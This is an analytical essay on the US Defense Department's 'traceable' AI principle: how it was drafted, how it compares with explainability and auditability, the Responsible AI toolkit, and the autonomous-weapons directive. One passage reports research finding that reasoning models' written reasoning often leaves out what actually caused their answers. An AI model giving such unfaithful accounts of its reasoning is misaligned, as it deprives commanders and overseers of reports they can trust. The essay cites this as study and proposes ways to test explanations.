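# The US Defense Department's "traceable" AI principle and what it demands of military explainability

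## What does the "traceable" principle say, and where did it come from?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI) in both combat and non-combat settings. The third, "traceable", concerns how well people in the department understand the AI they build and use, and what records they keep of it for others to check. It is less clear whether the principle obliges the military to use AI whose individual answers somebody can explain. It does not use the word "explain", but several people who wrote about it at the time thought it required something like this.

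The question arises because of machine learning. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, and an engineer can read them to find out why the program gave a particular answer. The developer of a machine-learning model instead supplies examples, such as thousands of aerial photographs that people have labelled "truck" or "no truck", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The developer can then test the model on new photographs, find that it is nearly always right, and still have no idea why it mistook a particular shadow for a truck. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, called this the "black box" problem in its October 2019 report, *AI Principles*, and said it often leads to a lack of trust.

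People who want to do something about the black box may want explainability, interpretability or auditability. A system has explainability if a person can get a reason for a particular output, for example that the model called a shape a truck because of its cargo bed and would have answered otherwise without it. Such a reason often comes after the fact, from a separate method or from the model itself, and may not match what caused the output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a model's internal workings directly. A model that consists of four yes-or-no questions is highly interpretable, while a large neural network, with its layers of connected processing units, is very hard to interpret. Auditability means that a system's design, data and operation leave records that someone else can check later, such as a log of which photographs were used in training, who labelled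 them and who ran the model on a given day. These records can be complete even when nobody can follow how the model produces its outputs.

### The Board's study

Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, asked the Board for principles in 2018, after a protest at Google, which the Board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had once run. Some 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a department effort to pick out suspected militants in aerial images with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Klare (2019) argued in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the department's leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's talent, feared more resistance, and started the study to show that they took ethics seriously. The department's own account, *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), is compatible with Klare's, but it traced the study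 to the department's AI strategy and did not mention Google. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, came close to Klare's account in February 2020, when he said that the principles were helping to win back support from the technology industry (PBS, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*).

The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* describes the 15-month study at length. The Board held closed sessions with invited experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It also held public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but not at Harvard, because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notice. Participants included Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI, and a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross,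 though the Board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials then questioned a draft closely to find problems it might cause in operations. In all, the Board counted more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments.

On 31 October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board met in public at Georgetown University and passed the principles unanimously. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record one subject of debate, the "off switch question", which concerned the fifth principle. They do not record anyone questioning the wording of "traceable".

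### The two wordings

The Board could only advise. Mark Esper, who had succeeded Mattis, had the principles adopted on 21 February 2020, by the dating of a later Department of Defense memorandum, and officials announced them three days afterwards. The department kept the Board's five headings and rewrote the sentences under them. In substance, the principles in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* are these:

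- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the AI, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
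- **Governable:** the department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that someone or something can shut down a system that misbehaves.

For "traceable" the Board's text and the adopted text compare as follows.

| Part of the sentence | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | Department of Defense, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to meet the standard | the department's "AI engineering discipline" | the department's "AI capabilities" |
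| The standard | "should be sufficiently advanced" | "will be developed and deployed" |
| Who understands | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| How well | "an appropriate understanding" | "an appropriate understanding" |
| What they understand | technology, development processes and operational methods | the same three things |
| Records | "including transparent and auditable methodologies", data sources and documentation | "including with transparent and auditable methodologies", data sources and documentation |

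Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers adapting the language to the department, and maintained that the Board's "spirit and intent" had survived. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he said the department had gone further than the Board on "traceable", since "relevant personnel" is broader than "technical experts".

This is right on its face, since the new phrase can cover the commander who orders the use of a system, the operator who runs it, the official who buys it and the lawyer who reviews it. But the principle does not identify the relevant personnel. A programme office could comply with the wording by counting only its own engineers, which would make the group no larger than the Board's. The word "appropriate", which nobody changed, also allows the standard to vary by role, so the adopted principle can cover more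 people while requiring less understanding from each. An appropriate understanding is presumably a deep one for an engineer, but for an operator it might amount to knowing what the system is for and when to distrust it.

I think the change from an engineering discipline to capabilities is the more important one, at least for anyone trying to check compliance.

The Board's sentence concerned the state of a profession within the department. The department could have met it by employing enough people who understood AI well, even if none of them understood a particular system. The adopted sentence applies to the AI itself, in deployment as well as development, so an inspector has something to examine in each case. It omits the Board's aim that the engineering should mature.

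The word "with" in the adopted sentence may matter too. In the Board's sentence, auditable methods and documents are among the things that experts understand. In the adopted one, they read more naturally as means by which the department develops and deploys AI, which would make auditability a condition on the work itself. The grammar is loose in both versions, so this difference supports only a tentative conclusion.

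A change to the "responsible" principle also bears on "traceable". The Board had made human beings answerable for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the department removed "outcomes". *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had singled out that word as the most important part of the principle. Military law still holds people to account for unlawful acts, so the deletion hardly frees anyone from blame. But the adopted principles no longer state a duty to answer for outcomes, which would have given personnel a strong reason to find out how a system had reached them.

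### The Board's reasons

The Defense Innovation Board explained "traceable" in about two pages of its supporting document, nearly all of them about records. It started from its earlier study of military software, in which it had urged the department to adopt commercial industry's tools and practices, and it treated traceability as part of keeping up with those tools and practices.

The Board wanted the appropriate people in the department to receive design methods, design documents and data sources during development. It recommended "datasheets for datasets", forms on which the makers of a dataset record how and when they collected it, whom or what it samples, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what uses they intended. It also mentioned "model cards", which are similar documents for models.

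Traceability is harder after deployment because some systems keep learning from new data, and nobody can trace all of it. The Board suggested automatic probes, in which engineers periodically feed the system hypothetical cases and look for bias, brittleness or a drift in behaviour as conditions depart from those of training. It thought the results could provide a sufficient history of the system's operation. It also proposed logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and reviews after a deployment, though it warned that small devices in the field may lack the storage for such reviews. Probes can show that a model tends to mistake buses for trucks at dusk, but they don't explain why it made a particular mistake.

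According to a footnote, the Board chose the word "traceable" to align with the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had approved in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats traceability and explainability separately. It places traceability under robustness, security and safety, and applies it to datasets, processes and decisions made during a system's life, so that people can analyse the system's outcomes and answer inquiries. A different principle, "transparency and explainability", is meant to let people understand an outcome and challenge it on the basis of the factors and logic behind it. The OECD's 2024 revision moved traceability to "accountability" and left explainability where it was. The Board therefore borrowed the word that the OECD uses for records, although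 those records would have to be fairly detailed for people to analyse outcomes with them.

The Board did not ask for explanations of single outputs in its discussion of "traceable". It came closest under "reliable", where it wrote that there "may be a need for explainable AI", meaning AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation or action. It pointed to research by DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, and called understanding that logic critical to trust, at least in the near term. But it added that the level of "explainability or assurance" should depend on the mission. It asked for a higher level of assurance where lives are at stake, but did not mention explainability in that sentence. Testing can supply assurance without any explanation, so even this passage does not require explainability.

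Readers in 2019 and 2020 often interpreted the word more broadly, to cover how a system reaches its decisions. Klare thought the Board wanted humans to be able to trace, and hence correct, AI systems' decision-making processes. CNAS read the principle as giving engineers insight into how a system arrives at its outcome, and PBS reported that decisions made by automated systems should be "traceable". The phrase "operational methods" gives these readings some support, but an engineer can know how a kind of system operates in general without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

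### Early reception

Critics objected to the word "appropriate". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told reporters that it was "open to a lot of interpretations" and worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) complained that the principles gave little detail about the battlefield. According to PBS, Shanahan replied that the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. US diplomats had defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons on similar grounds in 2016.

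This is a fair reason for the department not to prescribe a technique. It is a weaker reason for leaving open who the relevant personnel are, or who decides whether their understanding is good enough. New technology does not make the answers to those organisational questions obsolete as quickly.

The other complaint was that the recommendations were not binding. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, a commentary on the Board's proposal, acknowledged this but expected the department to carry out a substantial number of them. It also said critics and the military could both take the report as a signal of good faith, since neither wanted out-of-control weapons. CNAS welcomed the proposal as a milestone and said the real challenge, adoption and implementation, was only beginning.

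Adopting the principles left open how the department would enforce them. At the February briefing, officials said that the department would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles. Shanahan also spoke of putting "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they planned to abide by them, and added, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it", according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). These statements are in tension, because the company that builds a system holds much of what "traceable" calls for, such as data sources and design documents. If the department does not require the company to hand these over, it may find out only at the end that it cannot check whether the system meets the principle. Officials left the details to a steering group, which was to write guidance on procurement, safeguards and training. They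 declined to name its members or the person leading the work.

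## Does "traceable" require that a commander can be told why a system gave its answer?

People who ask the military for traceable AI could want at least four things: records of a system's data and design, logs that let an investigator reconstruct an event, training that teaches users the system's limits, or a reason for each output, which a commander could hear before acting on it.

The adopted principle covers records, since it lists auditable methodologies, data sources and documentation. It does not mention logs of particular events, but without them an auditor could hardly check how a system operated. The principle also implies training, because it requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding, and few will acquire one unaided. The Defense Innovation Board was more specific. In a chapter on the department's existing ethics, it wrote that commanders, operators and legal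 advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. They should know how a system operates, how it is supposed to perform and how to use it safely.

The principle gives much weaker support to a requirement to explain each output. Everything it says people should understand is general, so a duty to explain individual outputs would have to rest on the word "appropriate". The argument would be that for some jobs, an understanding without reasons is not good enough. The wording leaves room for this argument but does not state it.

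### From principle to worksheet

The principle gained practical content in stages. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed all five principles in a Department of Defense memorandum and applied them to AI "of any scale", for business as well as for war. Her version of "traceable" omits the word "with" before "transparent and auditable methodologies", which restores the Board's grammar. The word is therefore weak evidence of what the principle requires.

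Hicks set out six tenets for what the department calls Responsible AI:

- **Governance:** oversight and accountability across the department.
- **Warfighter trust:** training for users, and a framework for testing.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and guidance for managing risk from purchase onwards.
- **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI as part of what the department specifies when it orders a system.
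- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with industry, universities and allies.
- **Workforce:** recruiting and educating people who can do the work.

The tenet on warfighter trust bears most directly on what a commander would know. Hicks wanted the testing framework to include "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". A confidence metric estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct, but does not give a reason for the answer. The word "explain" does not occur in the memorandum in any form.

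Hicks also ordered a plan with tasks and timelines within 150 days, by October 2021. The department issued it in June 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The Pathway contains 64 "lines of effort", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. They are grouped under the six tenets, and each is assigned to an office. Many concern tools and processes for applying the principles at every stage of a system's life. One of the first that the department completed required each military service and agency to appoint people to lead the work.

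Two parts of the Pathway matter especially for traceability. The first is its goal for warfighter trust, that operators be familiar and proficient enough with the technology to have "justified confidence" in it. An operator could reach that through training and test results alone. The second is a task to standardise definitions. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this task as foundational because the five principles alone are not enough to guide development, buying and operations. This is true of "traceable", since two offices that understand "appropriate understanding" differently can both report that they comply.

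The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the department, published its own guidelines in November 2021 after some 18 months of work, as Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. The vendor, the military customer and the Unit's programme manager fill in worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Eleven vendors tried them in 2022. In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, the Unit estimated that each worksheet took two to six hours and complained that some vendors' first answers were too short to assess. A contract may oblige a company to complete a worksheet, but no statute defines success. The Unit defines it as raising and documenting the issues, whether or not they are resolved.

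A vendor could therefore write that nobody can explain the model's outputs, and have completed the process properly.

The Unit did recommend that companies have explainability tools or get them from the department, and it was helping the Navy to buy some. But it found that explainability techniques had "often been deprioritized by vendors", because they were hard to build into existing software or the company lacked the staff. It also knew of no case of anyone in the defence enterprise auditing a deployed AI system. That is a more serious gap for "traceable" than a lack of explainability tools, because the principle does require auditable methods.

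### Where the word "explainability" appears

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, developed the Responsible AI Toolkit from these worksheets. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes the toolkit as the cornerstone of the Pathway, with more than 70 software tools and a six-step assessment that includes a step called "Log for Traceability". For each question, the toolkit identifies who should answer, who is accountable and whom the team should consult or inform. This partly identifies the relevant personnel, at least for the length of a project. Teams use the toolkit voluntarily and can tailor it.

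Most of what CDAO asks of a team concerns records and training. Its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks how the team collected and labelled its data, and how it will detect errors, measure error rates for different groups, and measure users' understanding. At deployment, CDAO asks what training end users have had in the system's functions, limitations and errors, and whether the training worked. CDAO also asks whether stakeholders and users can easily understand the bounds of responsible use.

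Two questions in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* mention explanation, both in the part on development and acquisition. The first, in a list about documentation, is whether the system's output automatically comes with "the explanation for the system's decision/behavior". This is the closest the department's guidance comes to requiring a reason for each output, and it is quite close, because the question assumes that an explanation exists and covers only whether the user gets it automatically. The second is whether the team has used tools for "explainability, uncertainty quantification, or competence estimation" to increase assurance and reduce human error. Uncertainty quantification estimates how unsure a model is, and competence estimation predicts where it will do well. Because of the "or", a team can use either of these without any explainability tool.

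Both are questions on a voluntary checklist, so a team may answer no and proceed. CDAO's classification is also evidence against treating them as part of what "traceable" means. A table in its February 2024 presentation, *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, lists explainability tools among technical aids for developers and testers, alongside tools that detect bias. It lists data cards and model cards in a different row, as the documents that provide traceability.

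The best evidence for a broader reading comes from outside the chain of command. *Responsible AI* (2022) is a set of training slides on "traceable" from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds. One slide includes the line "Rationale for decisions and recommendations are provided". The slides also include "Data should be understandable and explainable", which is about explaining the data rather than the decisions. They carry a notice that they are not official policy, and the line about rationale is a single bullet point that doesn't specify how detailed a rationale should be. Still, the people teaching the principle thought it included giving reasons.

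### An invented example

Suppose an image model labels a vehicle in a drone photograph as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The table lists what could satisfy each phrase of the principle in this invented case.

| Phrase in the principle | Records or knowledge that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "relevant personnel" with "an appropriate understanding" | A list naming the engineers, operators, commander and lawyer. The last three have passed a course on the model's known errors, such as its habit of mistaking crane lorries for launchers. |
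| "technology" | The engineers know the type of neural network, what input it takes and how it computes a score. |
| "development processes" | A history of every version of the model, with the test results for each. |
| "operational methods" | A written procedure giving the approved cameras and altitudes, the score at which an analyst must look, and the log entries to make. |
| "transparent and auditable methodologies" | Instructions with which an outside tester can repeat the training and the tests. |
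| "data sources" | A datasheet on the 40,000 training photographs: where they came from, who labelled them and how often the labellers disagreed. |
| "design procedure and documentation" | A model card, and notes on why the designers chose this model over others. |

An inspector could find all of this in order. The log would list the photograph, the model version and the operator on duty. An engineer could run the same photograph through the same version and get 0.87 again.

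But nobody has to be able to say why this vehicle got the label. The reason may have been the long tube on its back, the number of wheels, or the concrete under it. The engineer could print out every multiplication that led to the score, perhaps several billion of them, and still not know the reason. The system would be traceable in the sense that the records support, even though its output would be unexplained.

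### The argument for explanation

The case for requiring more starts from the Defense Innovation Board's account of responsibility. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Personnel remain responsible for their use of AI.
2. A commander can be responsible for using a system only if she is informed.
3. The appropriate understanding that "traceable" requires is whatever understanding this responsibility needs.
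4. Being informed, when she acts on an output, includes knowing why the system produced it.
5. So "traceable" requires that somebody can tell her why.

The first premise is the "responsible" principle. The premise that responsibility needs information comes from the Defense Innovation Board. The Board wrote that before commanders and operators can be held responsible, they need information on a system's behaviour, suitable training and a good picture of what is happening around them. It concluded that responsibility "requires certain epistemic thresholds", meaning minimum levels of knowledge. It also described understanding as necessary for humans "to remain involved and responsible". That gives the third step decent support, although the passage is not from the chapter on "traceable".

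Step four is not in the Board's report. "Information on a system's behavior" more naturally means how the system tends to act, though it could be stretched to include the cause of a single output. The Board also likened a commander's decision to giving consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. That comparison counts against step four too, because a patient can give informed consent to a general anaesthetic although doctors do not fully know how anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. The patient needs to know the risks and the alternatives. By the same reasoning, a commander would need to know the model's error rates and known limits, but not its inner workings.

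The comparison is imperfect because the patient accepts a risk to herself, while the commander imposes one on the people in the vehicle, who have not agreed to it. That difference is a reason to demand more evidence before the commander acts, but it is not obviously a reason to demand an explanation of why the system gave its answer. What the law of war requires the commander to know is a separate question.

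A defender of the department can reply that tested performance and known limits are enough. Commanders already rely on radars and human scouts based on their track records, without a full account of how either reached a particular answer.

A track record applies only to the conditions in which it was compiled. Suppose that half the vehicles in the test photographs were launchers, and that of the vehicles that scored about 0.87, 87 in 100 really were launchers. The odds at that score were 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. Since the odds were even before the score, the score multiplied them by about 6.7. Now suppose the drone flies over a district where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher. The odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 6.7 brings them to about 0.07 to 1. A vehicle that scores 0.87 there has roughly a 6 per cent chance of being a launcher, although the model works exactly as it did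 in the tests and the screen shows the same score.

An explanation of the label would not have revealed this error. The model may have relied on a sensible feature, the tube on the vehicle's back. The commander needed to know the share of launchers in the tests. She could have learned this from good records and good training, so auditability would have helped her more than explainability here.

An explanation can reveal a fault that is hard to spot from the documentation. Suppose that most launchers in the training photographs stood on concrete pads, and the model learned to look for the pads. If the test photographs came from the same collection, the model would pass its tests but later mistake fuel lorries parked on concrete for launchers. A good explanation, such as a map of the pixels that raised the score, would highlight the pad and not the vehicle. A very careful reader of the datasheet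 might also guess the problem, but only if she thought to consider concrete.

Under "reliable", the Board acknowledged this weakness of tests. It said traditional testing is insufficient for some machine-learning systems, partly because the conditions in which they are meant to work can be incredibly difficult to define. It thought adequate testing of several interacting AI systems "may in fact be impossible". It also warned that people may find it increasingly hard to tell when a system has left its domain of use. It proposed new research on testing, as well as checks while a system runs.

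But the weakness of tests does not establish that a commander must know why the model gave its label. The premise conflates two questions, why anybody should believe that the vehicle is a launcher and why the model labeled it one. An analyst can answer the first without the model by looking at the photograph, or at a second one from another angle. CDAO's *responsibility flows questionnaire* asks teams for something similar, a plan or an interface "to verify individual outputs of the system". If that check is independent and there is time for it, the commander can be properly informed about her target without understanding the model.

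Sometimes no such check exists. The Board's example was predictive software that continually takes in new data, for which there may be no established truth to compare an output with. If a system ranks people by how likely they are to attack a base next month, nobody can confirm the ranking from a photograph. A commander can then assess almost nothing except the factors behind the ranking, which makes the premise about knowing why hard to reject. An "appropriate" understanding could reasonably include reasons in that case but not in the launcher case. The duty would then depend on the task, which is also how the Board treated "explainability or assurance" under "reliable".

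### Whether explanations are any good

All of this assumes that the explanation is accurate and that people make good use of it. The department paid for much of the early research on both points. In DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, teams built systems that could explain themselves and tested the explanations on users. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. That last finding favours the argument from new conditions, though it comes from the programme's own managers and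 evaluators.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal et al. had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. With explanations, people and AI together were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's confidence, but people were more likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that explanations made no significant difference. Hardly any of this research involved soldiers, and an officer under fire may behave differently from a paid volunteer. But a commander would be worse off with an explanation than with a confidence score alone if the explanation made a wrong answer more convincing.

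The accuracy of explanations is a separate problem, and it has become more pressing as the department has moved beyond image models. The uses of AI that GAO examined for its 2026 report included automatic target recognition and "agentic AI", software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Such software usually runs on a language model, and many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could give a commander a plain-English explanation without extra work, provided it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

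A model's written reasoning may not show what drove its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by putting hints about the answer into test questions. Where a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out its actual cause. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

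The method matters more than the figures because it shows that people can test explanations much as they test labels. A programme office could plant a known cause, such as a false intelligence report, and count how often the system's stated reasons include it. Without such a test, a team could answer yes to CDAO's question about automatic explanations and still give the commander a reason that played no part in producing the output.

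## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" add for weapons?

Besides the five AI principles, weapons come under an older and more detailed rule, DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons with autonomous functions whether or not they use AI. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The current 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

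The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot by itself, as long as the operator chooses what it will attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous.

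The boundary can be hard to draw in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the operator's original choice of target still allows the swarm to hunt for the individual tanks.

### Review and testing

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The exemptions are:

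- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed craft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Outsiders have had little information about how the review works in practice, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) found that the department disclosed little. Congress has since required notice of any waiver and, through 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

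The testing rules have no such exemptions and also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. If a software change gives the weapon a new operating state, testers must examine its behaviour in that state. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. These rules produce evidence about what a weapon does, but a weapon could pass every test even if its model were a black box.

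### What the 2023 reissue changed

Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the reissue, told Breaking Defense at the time that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to support the reviews, but Breaking Defense later reported that it added no major new limits. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it was new, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 definition uses only "operator". This change hardly matters, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

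The changes relevant to explainability were more substantial. The reissue reprinted all five AI principles and made consistency with them a condition of senior approval, so an autonomous weapon that doesn't meet the "traceable" principle should not pass the review. It assigned two offices to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". It also added a clause containing the word "explainable", which does not appear in the "traceable" principle. The table shows what the 2023 directive requires people to understand and what it requires weapons to show them.

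| Subject | Wording | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies and data sources | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | A rule for designers of hardware and software |
| Interface | "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system | A rule for designers, which senior officials check before fielding |
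| Feedback | "transparent feedback on system status" | As for the interface |
| Controls | "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | As for the interface |
| Knowledge of operators and commanders | "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" | A rule for training and doctrine, which senior officials check before fielding |
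| Operators' training | training in "system capabilities, doctrine, and TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures) | The military services must certify it |
| Understanding of AI | the "traceable" principle in full | Applies to any AI in these weapons |

The clause on technologies and data sources is the department's strongest written support for explainable weapons. It requires the technology and data to be explainable, not each output, and "explainable by" means that personnel give the explanation. On the most natural reading, an engineer who could tell a review board how a missile's seeker recognises ships and where its training images came from would satisfy the clause. The clause could also be read more strictly, because a neural network is itself a technology, and people who cannot account for any of its outputs arguably cannot explain it. However, the clause calls only for "appropriate"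 features, in keeping with the consequences of an unintended attack.

The lists of what senior officials must verify cover the interface, feedback, training and the AI principles, but they do not repeat the clause. A weapon could therefore reach the field without any of those officials confirming that its technology is explainable.

"Feedback on system status" also does not have to include a reason for choosing a target. A screen that shows that a weapon is armed, searching and low on fuel gives feedback on its status.

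### Does the directive require a "human in the loop"?

Many people believe the directive requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each target before the weapon attacks it. A department official also told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive does not require an operator to approve every attack. If it did, its procedure for approving weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator" would make no sense. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It explains "human judgment" as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not have to include manual control. A commander who releases a weapon over a certain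 stretch of sea for an hour, to attack any warship of a certain class, could therefore have exercised the required judgment before the weapon found a target.

The official may have been describing practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no direct statement from the department that it had not done so.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

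The US Mission to the United Nations defended the wording in a 2016 statement. According to Just Security's summary, the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, also argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and that the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon.

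There is a reasonable case for requiring different levels of human judgment in different situations. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if an officer had to approve each shot. Planners of a strike on a house may have days, so they would have no excuse for letting software choose the house.

But the defence leaves open what level of judgment a given weapon needs. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the standard "has lacked a clear definition", and one critic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The senior review partly answers this for autonomous weapons, since somebody has to decide that the level is appropriate before the weapon goes ahead, but semi-autonomous weapons do not get that review.

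Many critics would prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats have used for over a decade. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would adopt it. According to The Debrief, the bill would require the department to name an accountable commander for every engagement involving an AI-enabled weapon, and that commander would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". According to Just Security, "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as the department's phrase. That is true of "meaningful", but "control" is stronger than "judgment", because a commander can use good judgment before a launch and have no control after it. The underlying disagreement is about whether judgment before the launch is enough.

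### What the law of war requires a commander to know

The law of war applies regardless of what "appropriate" means. Under the rule of distinction, a commander may direct attacks only at enemy fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if she expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. She must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is lawful and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that states these rules most fully, but it accepts their core as binding. The directive separately requires lawyers to review each weapon.

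Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, although they were not. The law does not require a commander's information to be certain, whether it comes from a machine or a scout, but it does not excuse a commander who could easily have found out more.

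These rules require a well-founded expectation of what an attack will do, which usually depends on knowing how well the weapon performs. None of them mentions how a weapon reasons. Suppose a drone searches an area for air-defence radars, and in trials 1 attack in 50 hit something else. If a commander launches ten and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one stray attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. She may lawfully accept that risk in an empty desert but may not near a town, and she can work this out without knowing how the drone recognises a radar.

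The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the drone's mistakes in the trials were all attacks on civilian weather radars, and the town's airport has one, all ten drones might attack it. She therefore needs to know what kinds of objects fool the drone, as well as how often it errs. This is knowledge of its "functioning, capabilities, and limitations", in the directive's words, which is more than an error rate but less than an explanation of each output.

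The law comes closer to requiring reasons when software performs part of the legal assessment. If a program estimates that a strike will kill two civilians, the commander must decide whether that number is excessive, and she remains responsible for relying on the estimate. She can hardly rely on it responsibly without knowing its main assumptions, such as that the building is empty at night. The duty to take precautions could also require her to read an explanation if one is available, reliable and quick to check. A duty on the department to build systems that provide explanations is much harder to derive from the word "feasible".

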